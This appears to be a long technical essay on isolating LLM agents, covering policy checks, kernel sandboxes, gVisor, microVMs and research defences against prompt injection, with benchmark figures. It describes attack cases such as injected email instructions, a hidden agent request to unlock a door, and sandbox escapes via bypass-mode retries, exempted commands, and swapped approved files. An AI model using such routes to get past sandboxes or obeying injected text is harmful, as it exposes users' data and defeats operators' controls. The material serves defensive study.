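The best argument for in-process checks is that they can use information the kernel lacks. Suppose an agent sends two commands to a customer database, one that reads ten records and one that deletes the table. Both leave the machine as encrypted bytes on the same connection, so a kernel rule about that connection has to allow both or neither. The harness has the tool's name and arguments before they are encrypted. A policy on Microsoft's home page uses them to allow a read and deny a `drop`, which deletes a table.

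The database could also block the deletion, even from a script, if the agent had a read-only login. But many outside services offer only a single login with broad permissions, and for those the harness may be the only practical place to enforce the rule.

Identity raises a similar problem. If five agents run inside one harness process, the kernel treats them as one program with one account, so only the harness can determine which agent made a request and that agent's ring. Microsoft makes a related argument for its Agent Control Specification, a module of the toolkit announced in June 2026. It argues that agent security is now scattered across system prompts, application code and separate policy engines, and cut off from the context of the agent's work.

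An early refusal is also more useful than a late one. When the toolkit denies a tool call, the agent receives a readable reason before anything has changed, and it can ask for approval or try another approach. A kernel denial may come halfway through a script, after earlier steps have altered files.

The checks have little effect on speed. In its launch post, Microsoft (2026) reports that the policy engine decides 99% of requests in under 0.1 milliseconds. At that rate, 200 tool calls would add about 20 milliseconds to a task that takes the model minutes. The 0.1-millisecond figure is for a single agent in a single process. Microsoft expects each message between agents on different machines to take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for verifying identities and crossing the network.

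In-process checks are portable too. Sandboxes differ between Linux, macOS and Windows, while the toolkit has versions for five programming languages and adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks. Developers can usually add the toolkit with a few lines of configuration, which matters if they would otherwise have no check at all.

Microsoft also compared its checks with instructions in the prompt. In the toolkit's April 2026 README, it reports that agents told to follow the rules violated policy in 26.67% of red-team tests, while agents behind the toolkit never did. Microsoft says the benchmark has 30 scenarios, so the first figure would correspond to eight violations, and warns that the results are specific to that suite. One would expect the checks to have some advantage, because whether a tool call matches a rule doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is.

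These are good reasons to check tool calls in the harness, especially for agents that cannot run code. For example, a customer service agent might have three fixed tools, which look up an order, issue a refund of up to 50 dollars and send a reply from a template. An injection can make the agent misuse those tools, but the ring check covers every action it can take because each one is a tool call. Giving the agent a shell, even if only for log files, would open a route around those checks.

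## Enforcing rings with the kernel and the processor

An operator can confine a running script by controlling what happens to its system calls. The host's kernel can block some of them, a second kernel written as an ordinary program can handle them, or a virtual machine can give the script its own complete kernel.

| Method | Where the agent's code runs | Where the enforcing code runs | What must be free of exploitable bugs |
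|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions under a shared kernel | Ring 3 | The host's kernel, in ring 0 | Every part of the host's kernel that the code can still reach |
| gVisor | Ring 3 | gVisor, in ring 3, backed by the host's kernel in ring 0 | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel behind it |
| MicroVM | Ring 3 inside a virtual machine, or ring 0 there if the code takes over the guest kernel | The hypervisor, in the host's ring 0, and a program that imitates devices, in the host's ring 3 | The hypervisor and the device program |

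The ring numbers in the table are those of x86 processors and are unrelated to the four agent rings. Arm processors, including Apple's, number their levels in the opposite direction, with programs at level 0, kernels at level 1 and hypervisors at level 2. All three methods depend on the processor working as designed. Flaws such as Spectre, disclosed in 2018, have let programs infer data across these boundaries.

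### Restrictions under a shared kernel

The oldest restriction is a separate user account with few permissions. If an agent's scripts run under their own account, ordinary file permissions can keep them out of the developer's home folder. But every program under one account has the same access, so newer mechanisms restrict a single process and any processes it starts.

Seccomp is a Linux feature that attaches a filter to a process. The kernel runs the filter at the start of every system call and refuses the calls it blocks, such as one that loads new code into the kernel. The filter can examine the call's number and arguments, but when a program opens a file, the path argument is only a memory address. The filter cannot read the text stored at that address, so it cannot distinguish a login key from a source file.

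Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a program give the kernel a list of folders and the actions permitted in each before it starts a script. The kernel then checks the script's requests against that list. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS and can also restrict network connections.

Namespaces change what a process can see. In its own file namespace, a process sees only the folders placed there, and in an empty network namespace it has no network connection. Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that sets up namespaces for one command. Containers combine namespaces with limits on memory and processor time, and usually add a seccomp filter. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, Docker blocks about 44 of Linux's more than 300 system calls by default.

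A restricted process passes its limits on to every process it starts. OpenAI relies on this in Codex. If the agent runs a build tool, which runs a test, which runs the stranger's script, all three stay within the same limits.

The main weakness is the kernel. A bug in any system call that the filter permits may let the script run code in ring 0, where it can switch off the restrictions. These mechanisms largely meet Anderson's criterion of always being invoked, but fall well short of his criterion of being small enough to verify. The Linux source code has tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only part of it.

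### How Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenShell apply them

Coding agents use much the same mechanisms but draw the boundary in different places. OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source program for running other companies' agents in sandboxes.

| | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Codex CLI | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it confines | Shell commands | Local commands | The whole agent |
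| Main mechanisms | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | Landlock, seccomp and a separate account |
| Default file access | Reads almost everything, writes to the project and a temporary folder | Writes to the project and temporary folders | Only the paths in its policy |
| Default network access | Through a proxy that asks about new destinations | None | Through a proxy that blocks unlisted destinations |

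A proxy is a program that makes connections on another program's behalf. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox and is the only route to the network for sandboxed commands. Anthropic notes that `ping` cannot reach the network from inside the sandbox, so the sandbox would have stopped the earlier attack that hid secret keys in a pinged address.

Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers (programs that supply extra tools) run outside this sandbox. A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading the developer's login key therefore does not stop the built-in Read tool. Li and colleagues found the reverse gap in Gemini CLI, where the shell made a write that the file tool had refused. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's standalone sandbox runtime.

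When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may retry it with a parameter that turns the sandbox off. In the default mode, a person has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. In bypass mode, the retry runs without a prompt. An attacker who controls the model can therefore turn the sandbox off in that mode, which violates Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. A strict setting disables the retry, and anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should use that setting.

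The two coding agents also behave differently when the sandbox cannot work. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. Codex refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Refusal is safer because a developer may not notice that the sandbox is missing.

According to NVIDIA, each OpenShell sandbox starts with a program called the supervisor, which drops privileges, applies the file and process rules, and then launches the agent. The supervisor shares a sandbox with the agent, much as Microsoft's middleware does in the one-container arrangement, but in OpenShell the kernel restricts the agent from its first instruction. NVIDIA also says that OpenShell refuses to create a sandbox whose processes run as root, the Linux administrator account.

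### A partial return of the execute bracket

Coding agents need something like the Multics execute bracket, because some files in a project folder run automatically outside the sandbox. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that run when someone commits or merges code. If a malicious script in the sandbox could edit a hook, it could add commands that would run with the developer's full access at the next commit.

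Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to Git hooks, shell startup files in the project folder and the files that configure Claude Code. Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders in the workspace read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Unlike the execute bracket, which covered all code, these lists protect only particular files. A sandboxed script can still change the project's tests or build instructions, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox.

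Exceptions can also give the agent a way out of the sandbox. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer might exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project. The agent can write that file and then run the exempted command, which has the developer's full access.

### gVisor: a kernel written as a program

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel between a container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them with its own code. In its usual configuration, that code runs in ring 3 like any other program.

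If the host's kernel has a bug in a rarely used networking call, a script in an ordinary container can make that call and exploit the bug directly. Under gVisor, gVisor handles the call with its own code, which probably lacks the bug. gVisor still needs the host's kernel for some work, such as obtaining memory, but a seccomp filter limits which calls it may make.

An attacker normally has to find a bug in gVisor and then a second one in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can reach. gVisor is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels written in C.

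### MicroVMs: a second ring 0

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, called the guest, on top of the host. The guest's kernel must be able to run in ring 0 without gaining control of the physical machine. Processors make this possible with two modes, which Intel calls root and non-root, each with its own rings 0 to 3.

The host runs in root mode and the guest in non-root mode. When the guest kernel attempts certain sensitive operations, the processor switches from the virtual machine to the hypervisor, the part of the host that manages virtual machines. Engineers sometimes call the hypervisor's extra privilege level "ring −1".

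The guest kernel controls which memory each of its programs may use, but the processor translates every guest address a second time, using tables that only the hypervisor can change. The guest kernel therefore cannot address the host's private memory.

If an untrusted script exploits a bug in the guest kernel, it gains ring 0 inside the virtual machine and can read everything in the guest. To reach the host, it still has to break out of the virtual machine, most likely by attacking the hypervisor or the host program that emulates the guest's disk and network card.

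MicroVMs, such as AWS's Firecracker, reduce that exposure by leaving out most virtual devices. Kata Containers puts each container, or small group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine while keeping the usual container commands. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because a bug in the hypervisor or a virtual device can undo the benefit.

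### One file-open request under each method

Suppose a script asks to open `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the developer's login key. The operator has shared only the project folder with the sandbox.

Under a shared kernel, with bubblewrap and seccomp:

1. The processor switches from ring 3 to the host's kernel in ring 0.
2. The seccomp filter allows the call, because almost every program has to open files.
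3. The kernel looks for the path in the script's own namespace, finds no such file and returns an error. If the operator had used Landlock instead, the kernel would find the key and refuse access.

Under gVisor:

1. The host's kernel passes the call to gVisor without acting on it.
2. gVisor looks for the path among the files that belong to the container and returns an error. The host's kernel never looks up the path.

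In a microVM:

1. The processor switches from ring 3 to ring 0 inside the virtual machine, and the guest kernel receives the call.
2. The guest kernel looks on its virtual disk, finds no such file and returns an error. If it has to read part of the disk to find out, the host's device program supplies the data from the file that stores the virtual disk.

If the operator had shared the whole home folder, the script would get the key under all three methods. gVisor would get the file from the host's kernel, and the guest kernel would request it from a file-sharing program on the host. Claude Code's shell sandbox has the same problem by default, since commands in it can read almost every file on the machine.

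### What the stronger boundaries cost

Anthropic's deployment guide gives these figures, without the hardware, test programs or dates behind them:

| Method | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Pure computation | About 0% slower |
| gVisor | Simple system calls | About 2 times slower |
| gVisor | Opening and closing many files | Up to 10–200 times slower |
| Firecracker | Start-up | Under 125 milliseconds |
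| Firecracker | Extra memory per microVM | Under 5 MiB |

The effect of gVisor on a whole task depends on how much of the task consists of slow calls. If f is the share of the original running time spent opening and closing files, and s is the slowdown for that work, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f × s

If a build spends 2% of its time this way, it takes 1.18 times as long with s = 10, which few people would notice, and almost five times as long with s = 200. Installing packages can involve thousands of small files, so an operator should time a real build before choosing gVisor.

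Start-up time matters less if the agent keeps one microVM for a session. Even if each of 200 shell commands got a new Firecracker microVM, starting them would add at most 25 seconds in total at the quoted start-up time. The 5 MiB is only Firecracker's own overhead, and the guest's operating system and programs need memory too.

### SideKernel: a microVM for a developer's Mac

Many developers use no sandbox, according to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a Georgia Tech project. In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 ran their agents in a sandbox and 35 had never done so, including 21 who had never considered it. A third of the 68 worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general is probably lower.

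Among 33 current and former sandbox users, only four complained about slowness. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting up their tools again, and seven found file sharing hard or slow.

SideKernel is meant to remove those obstacles for people who run Claude Code on a Mac. A developer types `sk` in a project folder, and a new microVM starts with that folder shared. The microVM runs Ubuntu with a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it can run `sk-drop` to request the file, and the developer has to approve the request outside the sandbox.

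SideKernel's network switch blocks all outgoing traffic except connections to Anthropic's model service, and turning the network back on requires approval. SideKernel cannot yet allow a chosen list of other sites, so a developer who needs to install a package has to open the network completely.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 yes-or-no tests of built-in features:

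| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel tie for the top score, but they differ in an important way for security. Docker Sandboxes can restrict the network to a list of sites and show which sites the agent contacted, while SideKernel gains points for features such as pasting images. Prasakis was both developer and tester, and none of the tests tried to break out of a sandbox. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's code, so the argument for its security rests on the general design of microVMs.

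Some of SideKernel's conveniences also weaken the boundary. When a program in the microVM opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, which could expose a malicious service there. The `save` command carries installed packages and settings over to later sandboxes. Prasakis lists no risk for it, but if a compromised agent ran `save`, it could probably carry over the attacker's changes too.

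### A Kubernetes design for many agents

Companies that run agents on shared servers have a different problem, because the agent may have credentials for the servers themselves. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for Kubernetes that assumes an attacker already has full control of the agent.

The layers cover identity, authorization, isolation of running code, the network, tool calls, data and secrets, and monitoring. When the agent needs to run generated code, it gets a temporary sandbox under gVisor or Kata with no cluster credentials and normally no outside network access. The agent's own container has no route to the service that controls the cluster. The agent's requests go through a gateway to separate tool programs, which hold the credentials.

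That service also checks every change itself. One example rule forbids any agent account from shutting down a program by reducing it to zero running copies. The gateway has a similar rule, but if that rule is missing or an attacker bypasses it with a stolen credential, the cluster's own check still refuses the change.

How much an operator has to build depends on the cloud provider:

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
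|---|---|---|---|
| Managed sandbox | gVisor | Kata | None |
| Network rules by site name | Built in | Paid add-on | Needs extra software |

Podala Narasimha evaluates the layers by following four imagined attacks through them, and reports no measurements of speed or attack success. In one attack, malicious code tries to read a cluster credential and then exploit the host's kernel. It faces four controls, including Tetragon, a monitoring tool that is supposed to kill any sandbox process that opens a credential file.

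That control probably would not work as written. Tetragon monitors the host's kernel, but under gVisor or Kata the file-open request goes to a different kernel. The other three controls are sounder. The sandbox contains no credential, the second kernel shields the host, and the code has no network connection to send data out through.

### Mounted folders

An agent repairing a build in a sandbox needs the project's files, and the simplest way to provide them is to mount (share) the developer's folder with write access. A script in the sandbox could then damage the developer's own files, for example by deleting the source code or altering the tests, even if the sandbox is a microVM.

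An operator can instead give the sandbox a copy of the files, or use an overlay, which stores changes separately from the originals. Someone can then review the changes before accepting them. This protects better than a list of forbidden files, though a reviewer may miss a malicious line in a large change.

Lists of forbidden files can also have gaps. On Linux, Anthropic's standalone runtime builds its list when the sandbox starts, so the list does not cover the Git hooks of any repository the agent later downloads into the project. Anthropic advises developers to review anything the session created.

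Read-only sharing stops sandboxed code from changing files but not from reading or disclosing them. Project folders often contain passwords and keys in files such as `.env`, so an operator should remove these secrets before sharing the folder.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

If a login key is inside the sandbox, any script there may be able to read it, whichever kernel handles the request. Keeping the key out of the sandbox is safest. In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available while a set-up script installs packages, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

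If an agent uses an outside service throughout its task, a proxy outside the sandbox can instead hold the real key and add it to outgoing requests. Claude Code can give commands a meaningless placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the key on the way out. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. The developer should name the sites that may receive each key, because otherwise the proxy will send the key to any allowed site that gets the placeholder.

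Hiding the key does not stop an attacker from using it. If the key can delete repositories and the proxy forwards every request, a prompt-injected agent can delete repositories without seeing the key. The proxy is then a confused deputy. To prevent this, the proxy has to check what each request does.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's web version gives the sandbox only a limited Git credential, and a proxy adds the real one after confirming that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch. This is close to a Multics gate, since the less privileged code can use the real credential only through a fixed check.

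### Allowed network destinations

A list of allowed sites limits where data can go, but data could still leak through any site on it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that an agent can send project files, credentials or its conversation history to any site it can reach. For example, allowing `github.com` lets the agent fetch a public package, but a script could also use that access to upload files to an attacker's repository.

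The site's name can be misleading too. Unless a proxy decrypts the traffic, it can read only the name the program gives when connecting. In a technique called domain fronting, the program gives an allowed name but puts a forbidden one inside the encrypted request. If the same hosting company serves both sites, the request may reach the forbidden site.

OpenShell decrypts web traffic by default and can check the type and address of each request, so an operator could allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads. But these rules start in audit mode, which logs violations without blocking them, until the operator switches to enforcement.

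OpenShell can also allow only a particular program to reach a destination. A rule might let Git connect to GitHub but block a Python script from doing so. The script may still be able to send data there by running Git.

OpenAI says its own policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This suits staff who know which sites a task needs. The policy is harder to apply to an unattended agent, because nobody is there to approve a new site.

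The sandbox usually has to allow connections to the model service, because the agent needs its model. Podala Narasimha lists this service among the remaining leaks, since any data in the agent's input goes there by design. A script could also try to upload files to the service under the attacker's account. To stop this, the proxy has to replace or reject any credentials the script supplies.

### An illustrative mapping of the four agent rings

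The following mapping is an illustration and is not part of Microsoft's specification. It gives the least trusted code the strongest boundary.

| Agent ring | Where scripts run | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A new microVM for each task | Read-only copy of selected files | None | None |
| 2 | A microVM for each session | Writable copy of the project | Package registry, through a proxy | None inside the sandbox |
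| 1 | The same kind of microVM as Ring 2 | As in Ring 2, plus what its fixed tools can reach | As in Ring 2, plus the tools' own connections | Held by the tools, outside the sandbox |
| 0 | The operator's separate account on the host | Policies, trust scores and proxy settings | As the operator needs | Held by the operator |

By default, the toolkit does not let Ring 3 agents start any processes. This mapping lets them run scripts because the microVM limits what the scripts can do.

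Ring 1 agents can do more than Ring 2 agents, but only through fixed tools such as `deploy_release`. Their scripts get no extra access. In the earlier formula, E(k) = P(k) ∪ A, the set A is now whatever a script can do inside the sandbox, instead of whatever the developer's account can do. If Ring 2's permissions already include all of that, then E(k) = P(k), and the two rings remain different.

Separate sandboxes also protect agents in the same ring from each other. Two Ring 2 agents that each have their own microVM and copy of the project cannot overwrite each other's plans.

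Enforcing rings with the kernel makes changing them slower. A running process cannot remove its seccomp or Landlock restrictions, and OpenShell has to recreate a sandbox to change its file or process rules. An agent that moves from Ring 3 to Ring 2 therefore needs a new sandbox.

Lowering an agent's ring in the harness when a temporary elevation ends does not change the sandbox where its scripts are already running. If an agent moves from Ring 3 to Ring 2 for five minutes and starts a script, the script keeps its writable files and network access after the five minutes end. The operator has to destroy the Ring 2 microVM when the elevation expires.

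## Controls on misuse that a ring permits

Suppose an assistant in Ring 1 manages a person's email. Reading a message requires only Ring 3, but sending one requires Ring 1 because sending is irreversible. The person asks for a summary of new mail. A stranger's message contains an instruction to forward the latest letter from the person's clinic to an outside address, and the model follows it. Both tool calls pass the ring check, and the breach detector reports nothing. A sandbox doesn't help either, because the assistant needs its connection to the mail service.

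The assistant is a confused deputy, like the Multics procedure that might have overwritten the ledger. The stranger can put text into the mailbox but cannot read the clinic's letter or send mail from the account. The assistant can do both, and it used that authority for the stranger. If the operator only wants summaries, a tool allowlist without the sending tool solves the problem, but an assistant that also answers mail needs both the reading and sending tools.

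An agent can also be another agent's deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a search agent that had hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it broadcast the request to all the other agents, and the smart-lock agent opened the door.

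Under Microsoft's rules, the call would pass even if the search agent were in Ring 3 and the lock agent in Ring 1. The ring check doesn't consider which agent made the call, and the limit on child agents doesn't apply because the search agent did not start the lock agent.

### Ranking the text a model reads

One response is to give privilege levels to text. In 2024, OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the model should follow the instruction from the more trusted source when two conflict. In the mail example, the person's request for a summary should outrank the stranger's instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the hierarchy had three levels and that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to follow it using synthetic examples of conflicting instructions.

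Training has to cover every pair of levels that might conflict. With k levels there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three levels give 3 pairs and five give 10. Agents read from many kinds of sources, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a small set of labels fixed during training is too limiting for them.

The more basic objection is that training produces a preference, which is weaker than an enforced boundary. The model processes the stranger's words the same way as the user's, so the hierarchy still depends on the model's judgement and fails Anderson's criteria.

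### Provenance rings inside the model

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, try to make the ranking part of the model's computation. The application labels every piece of text with one of four provenance rings, according to where the text came from:

| Provenance ring | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user's messages and other text the application trusts |
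| 3 | Outside text the application does not trust |

These rings rank text, and are separate from the rings that limit an agent's actions.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues add a second list of numbers that depends on the token's ring:

x = E(token) + α × O(ring)

Training adjusts both lists and the factor α, which starts at 0.1.

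The more important change is to attention, the step in which the model works out how much each token should draw on each earlier one. For token i and an earlier token j, the score is

a(i, j) = (q(i) · k(j)) / √d + B(ring of i, ring of j)

The first term measures how well the contents of the two tokens match, with d as the length of the lists being compared. An ordinary model has only this term, so a token's source has no direct effect on its score. B is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of rings. Before the final stage of training, 14 of them are zero. The other two are a large negative number, −δ, and apply when tokens in Ring 1 or Ring 2 draw on tokens in Ring 3. The Ring 1 entry keeps outside text from influencing the model's answer directly, and the Ring 2 entry keeps it from doing so indirectly through later text from the user.

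The model converts scores to weights with an exponential function, so the penalty multiplies an outside token's weight, relative to the others, by e^(−δ). If δ were 10, this relative weight would fall by a factor of about 22,000 but stay above zero, so the penalty would suppress the token very strongly without blocking it completely.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The middle column shows results for a version with the same training data but no provenance rings.

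| Test set | No defence | Training only | Training and provenance rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP (similar to the training data) | 32.50% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.14% | 8.62% | 0.00% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.22% | 0.33% | 0.00% |

Against familiar attacks, training alone worked almost as well as using rings. The rings made more difference against unfamiliar attacks. With the rings in place, fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded even when they were optimised using full access to the model's weights.

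The protection depends on correct labels. When Zhang and colleagues set the attention penalty to zero in the finished model, between 68% and 90% of attacks succeeded, far more than against the original model. This suggests that the finished model had little resistance apart from the penalty. If an application mistakenly labelled a stranger's email as Ring 2, the user might be worse off than with no defence.

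Labelling also causes trouble for the design in the mail example. In the training data based on SEP, only the injected instruction is in Ring 3, and the document around it is in Ring 2. A mail program can identify a whole message as coming from a stranger, but it cannot identify which line is the attack. If the whole message goes in Ring 3, the model can barely use it and so cannot summarise it, but if the message goes in Ring 2, the attack gets through. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate Ring 3 text as strongly as injected text, and suggest finer labels or a separate detector.

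The utility test does not measure this drawback, because its 805 prompts test ordinary instruction-following and include no outside documents. A judge model compared answers to these prompts and chose the modified Llama's 48.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Agents that work over many turns have a further gap, because everything the model writes goes into Ring 1, even a summary of Ring 3 text. An attacker's claim that survives into the summary would gain trust. Multics used the effective ring to prevent this for addresses.

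### Rules about the path between tools

An operator can instead leave the model unchanged and restrict how information moves between tools. Ji and colleagues do this with SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which the system applies an administrator's rules to every program and no program can exempt itself. SELinux, a Linux security module that works this way, inspired SEAgent's policy language.

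Each tool in SEAgent has five labels:

- its target (local, external or physical);
- its action (read, write or execute);
- its sensitivity (low, moderate or high);
- the integrity of what it returns (trusted or unfiltered);
- the privacy of what it returns (general or personal).

While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for every request and every result. Before each tool call, it looks for forbidden paths in the graph. One of the policies that Ji and colleagues wrote fits the mail example:

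- **Goal:** deny.
- **Path:** from any tool, through any number of steps, to the tool that sends email.
- **Rule:** the starting tool is highly sensitive and returns personal data.

When the assistant opens the clinic's letter, SEAgent draws an arrow from the mail reader to the assistant. Forwarding the letter would complete a forbidden path, so SEAgent blocks the attempt. Ordinary code applies this rule, so the stranger's wording makes no difference. A similar policy protects the smart lock by denying any path from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above low.

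This adds a record of earlier steps to the ring. The ring check alone would treat the call to send mail the same way whether the assistant had just read the clinic's letter or a weather report.

The policy also blocks the user's own request to forward the letter to a relative, because the graph records where the data went but not whether the user wanted it to go there. An operator can loosen the policy by having SEAgent prompt the user for approval, or by adding an exception for certain addresses. The user can also choose to allow a pattern permanently. If that permission doesn't specify the recipient, an attacker's request could use it too.

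SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' working context after each request. If it kept the old graph, an earlier web search could make an unrelated request look like an attack. It also clears the context because a hidden instruction left there could take effect later. A separate model chooses which past entries the next request needs, and SEAgent restores their arrows.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with email, banking, messaging and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an agent with no defence and never against SEAgent. The result depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked, and on policies written for these kinds of attack. SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, so a new kind of attack would need a new policy. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy only by working through the smart-lock case, because no large benchmark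 for it existed.

SEAgent raised two false alarms on API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use. Both came from tasks with three or more tools, a false-alarm rate of 5.13% for those tasks. In each, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also give attackers a way around the policy.

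Besides raising false alarms, SEAgent can reduce the accuracy of tool calls. With its memory component switched on, it made correct tool calls 68.29% of the time, against 72.97% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, the figure fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent with the tools

An attacker can do harm without changing which tools an agent uses. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and another processes untrusted text. A homeowner asked CaMeL to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL made the planned tool calls with that ID, giving the wrong person access.

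Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call this data injection. Their system, PFI, divides an agent in two. The trusted agent can use every tool but does not read untrusted text unless the user approves. The untrusted agent reads that text but by default has no tools. A request to summarise new mail would go like this:

1. The trusted agent calls the mail reader.
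2. PFI stores the messages and gives the trusted agent a placeholder, `#DATA0`.
3. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to summarise `#DATA0`.
4. The untrusted agent reads the stranger's instruction but has no tool for sending mail. PFI stores its summary as `#DATA1`.
5. The trusted agent puts `#DATA1` in its answer, and PFI asks the user to approve this before inserting the summary.

PFI raises an alert in step 5 because the summary could contain a false claim or a malicious link. It raises one for the same reason when a placeholder appears in a tool call that the untrusted agent could not make on its own. In the homeowner's case, the ID would be a placeholder, so PFI would show its value and source before granting access.

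A third kind of alert appears when the trusted agent tries to follow untrusted text as instructions. In the build example, PFI would show the developer the edited setup notes and ask whether to trust them. A developer who requested the installation might well approve them without noticing the added command.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four commercial models from 2024. Attacks on an ordinary agent using GPT-4o succeeded in 81.44% of AgentDojo tasks and in every task in a set of shell tasks. None succeeded against PFI. But they count an attack as stopped if it raises an alert, so this result depends on the user refusing. By the same measure, an agent that asked permission for every tool call also had no successful attacks.

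PFI's advantage over that agent is that it prompts the user less often, with 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task instead of 4.11. Someone who gave it 20 such tasks a day would still see about 30 alerts. Users can reduce the number by marking sources as trusted, but an attacker who controls a trusted source then gets past the check.

PFI also completes fewer tasks: it finished 61.86% of the AgentDojo tasks, while the ordinary agent finished 81.44% (coincidentally the same figure as its attack rate). In about three-quarters of the failures that Kim and colleagues analysed, the model had misused a placeholder or written a poor request to the untrusted agent. Current models may well do better. Running two agents took 63% more time and 91% more tokens on AgentDojo, and the overhead was larger on the shell tasks.

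### Separate roles for proposing, approving, executing and auditing

Companies often forbid the employee who requests a payment from approving it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies this principle to an agent on a Windows computer by dividing the work among four roles:

- A planner drafts the action.
- A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
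- An auditor regularly reviews the log and reports anything unresolved.

The gate decides by fixed rules, without a language model. The system has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, so a person could realistically read all of it. The planner can submit an action as a shell command or as a typed record that lists the operation, full file paths and arguments. With a typed record, the gate does not have to interpret shell syntax.

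An approval covers the exact bytes that will run. When the gate approves a script, it stores the file's fingerprint, and the executor recomputes it just before running the file. Each approval works only once. Jing added both rules after tests showed that an attacker could get one file approved, replace it and run the replacement. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran.

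In the build example, these rules would not help if the approved version of `setup.sh` was already malicious or downloaded more code when it ran.

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous actions;
- 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action;
- 31 attacks on the approval process, such as changing a file after approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file.

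The main results come from the 117 disguised actions that could actually run:

| Controls | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks command text | 43.6% |
| The full system of four roles | 30.8% |
| The full system and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox alone accounts for the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. Rechecking the file before execution made no difference to these 117 cases, but it raised the share of attacks on the approval process that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

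The system with the sandbox refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of them. The refusals occurred because the gate allowed writing to temporary folders and the sandbox did not, so an operator could probably avoid many of them by making their rules match. The 11.1% figure leaves out the time people spend on approvals, because Jing counts a request for approval as if the action had gone ahead.

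The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, so Jing also ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five had an effect, or 7.6%. The model had also predicted that five of the 94 would succeed, but none of those five did. The model and the real sandbox agreed on 89.4% of the 94 cases, almost entirely because most actions failed in both. The model's overall rate may therefore be about right, but it does not reliably predict which attacks will work.

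One of the five was a real escape. The sandbox blocked the agent from deleting files elsewhere on the project folder's drive, but let it delete a file on another drive. The model had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there.

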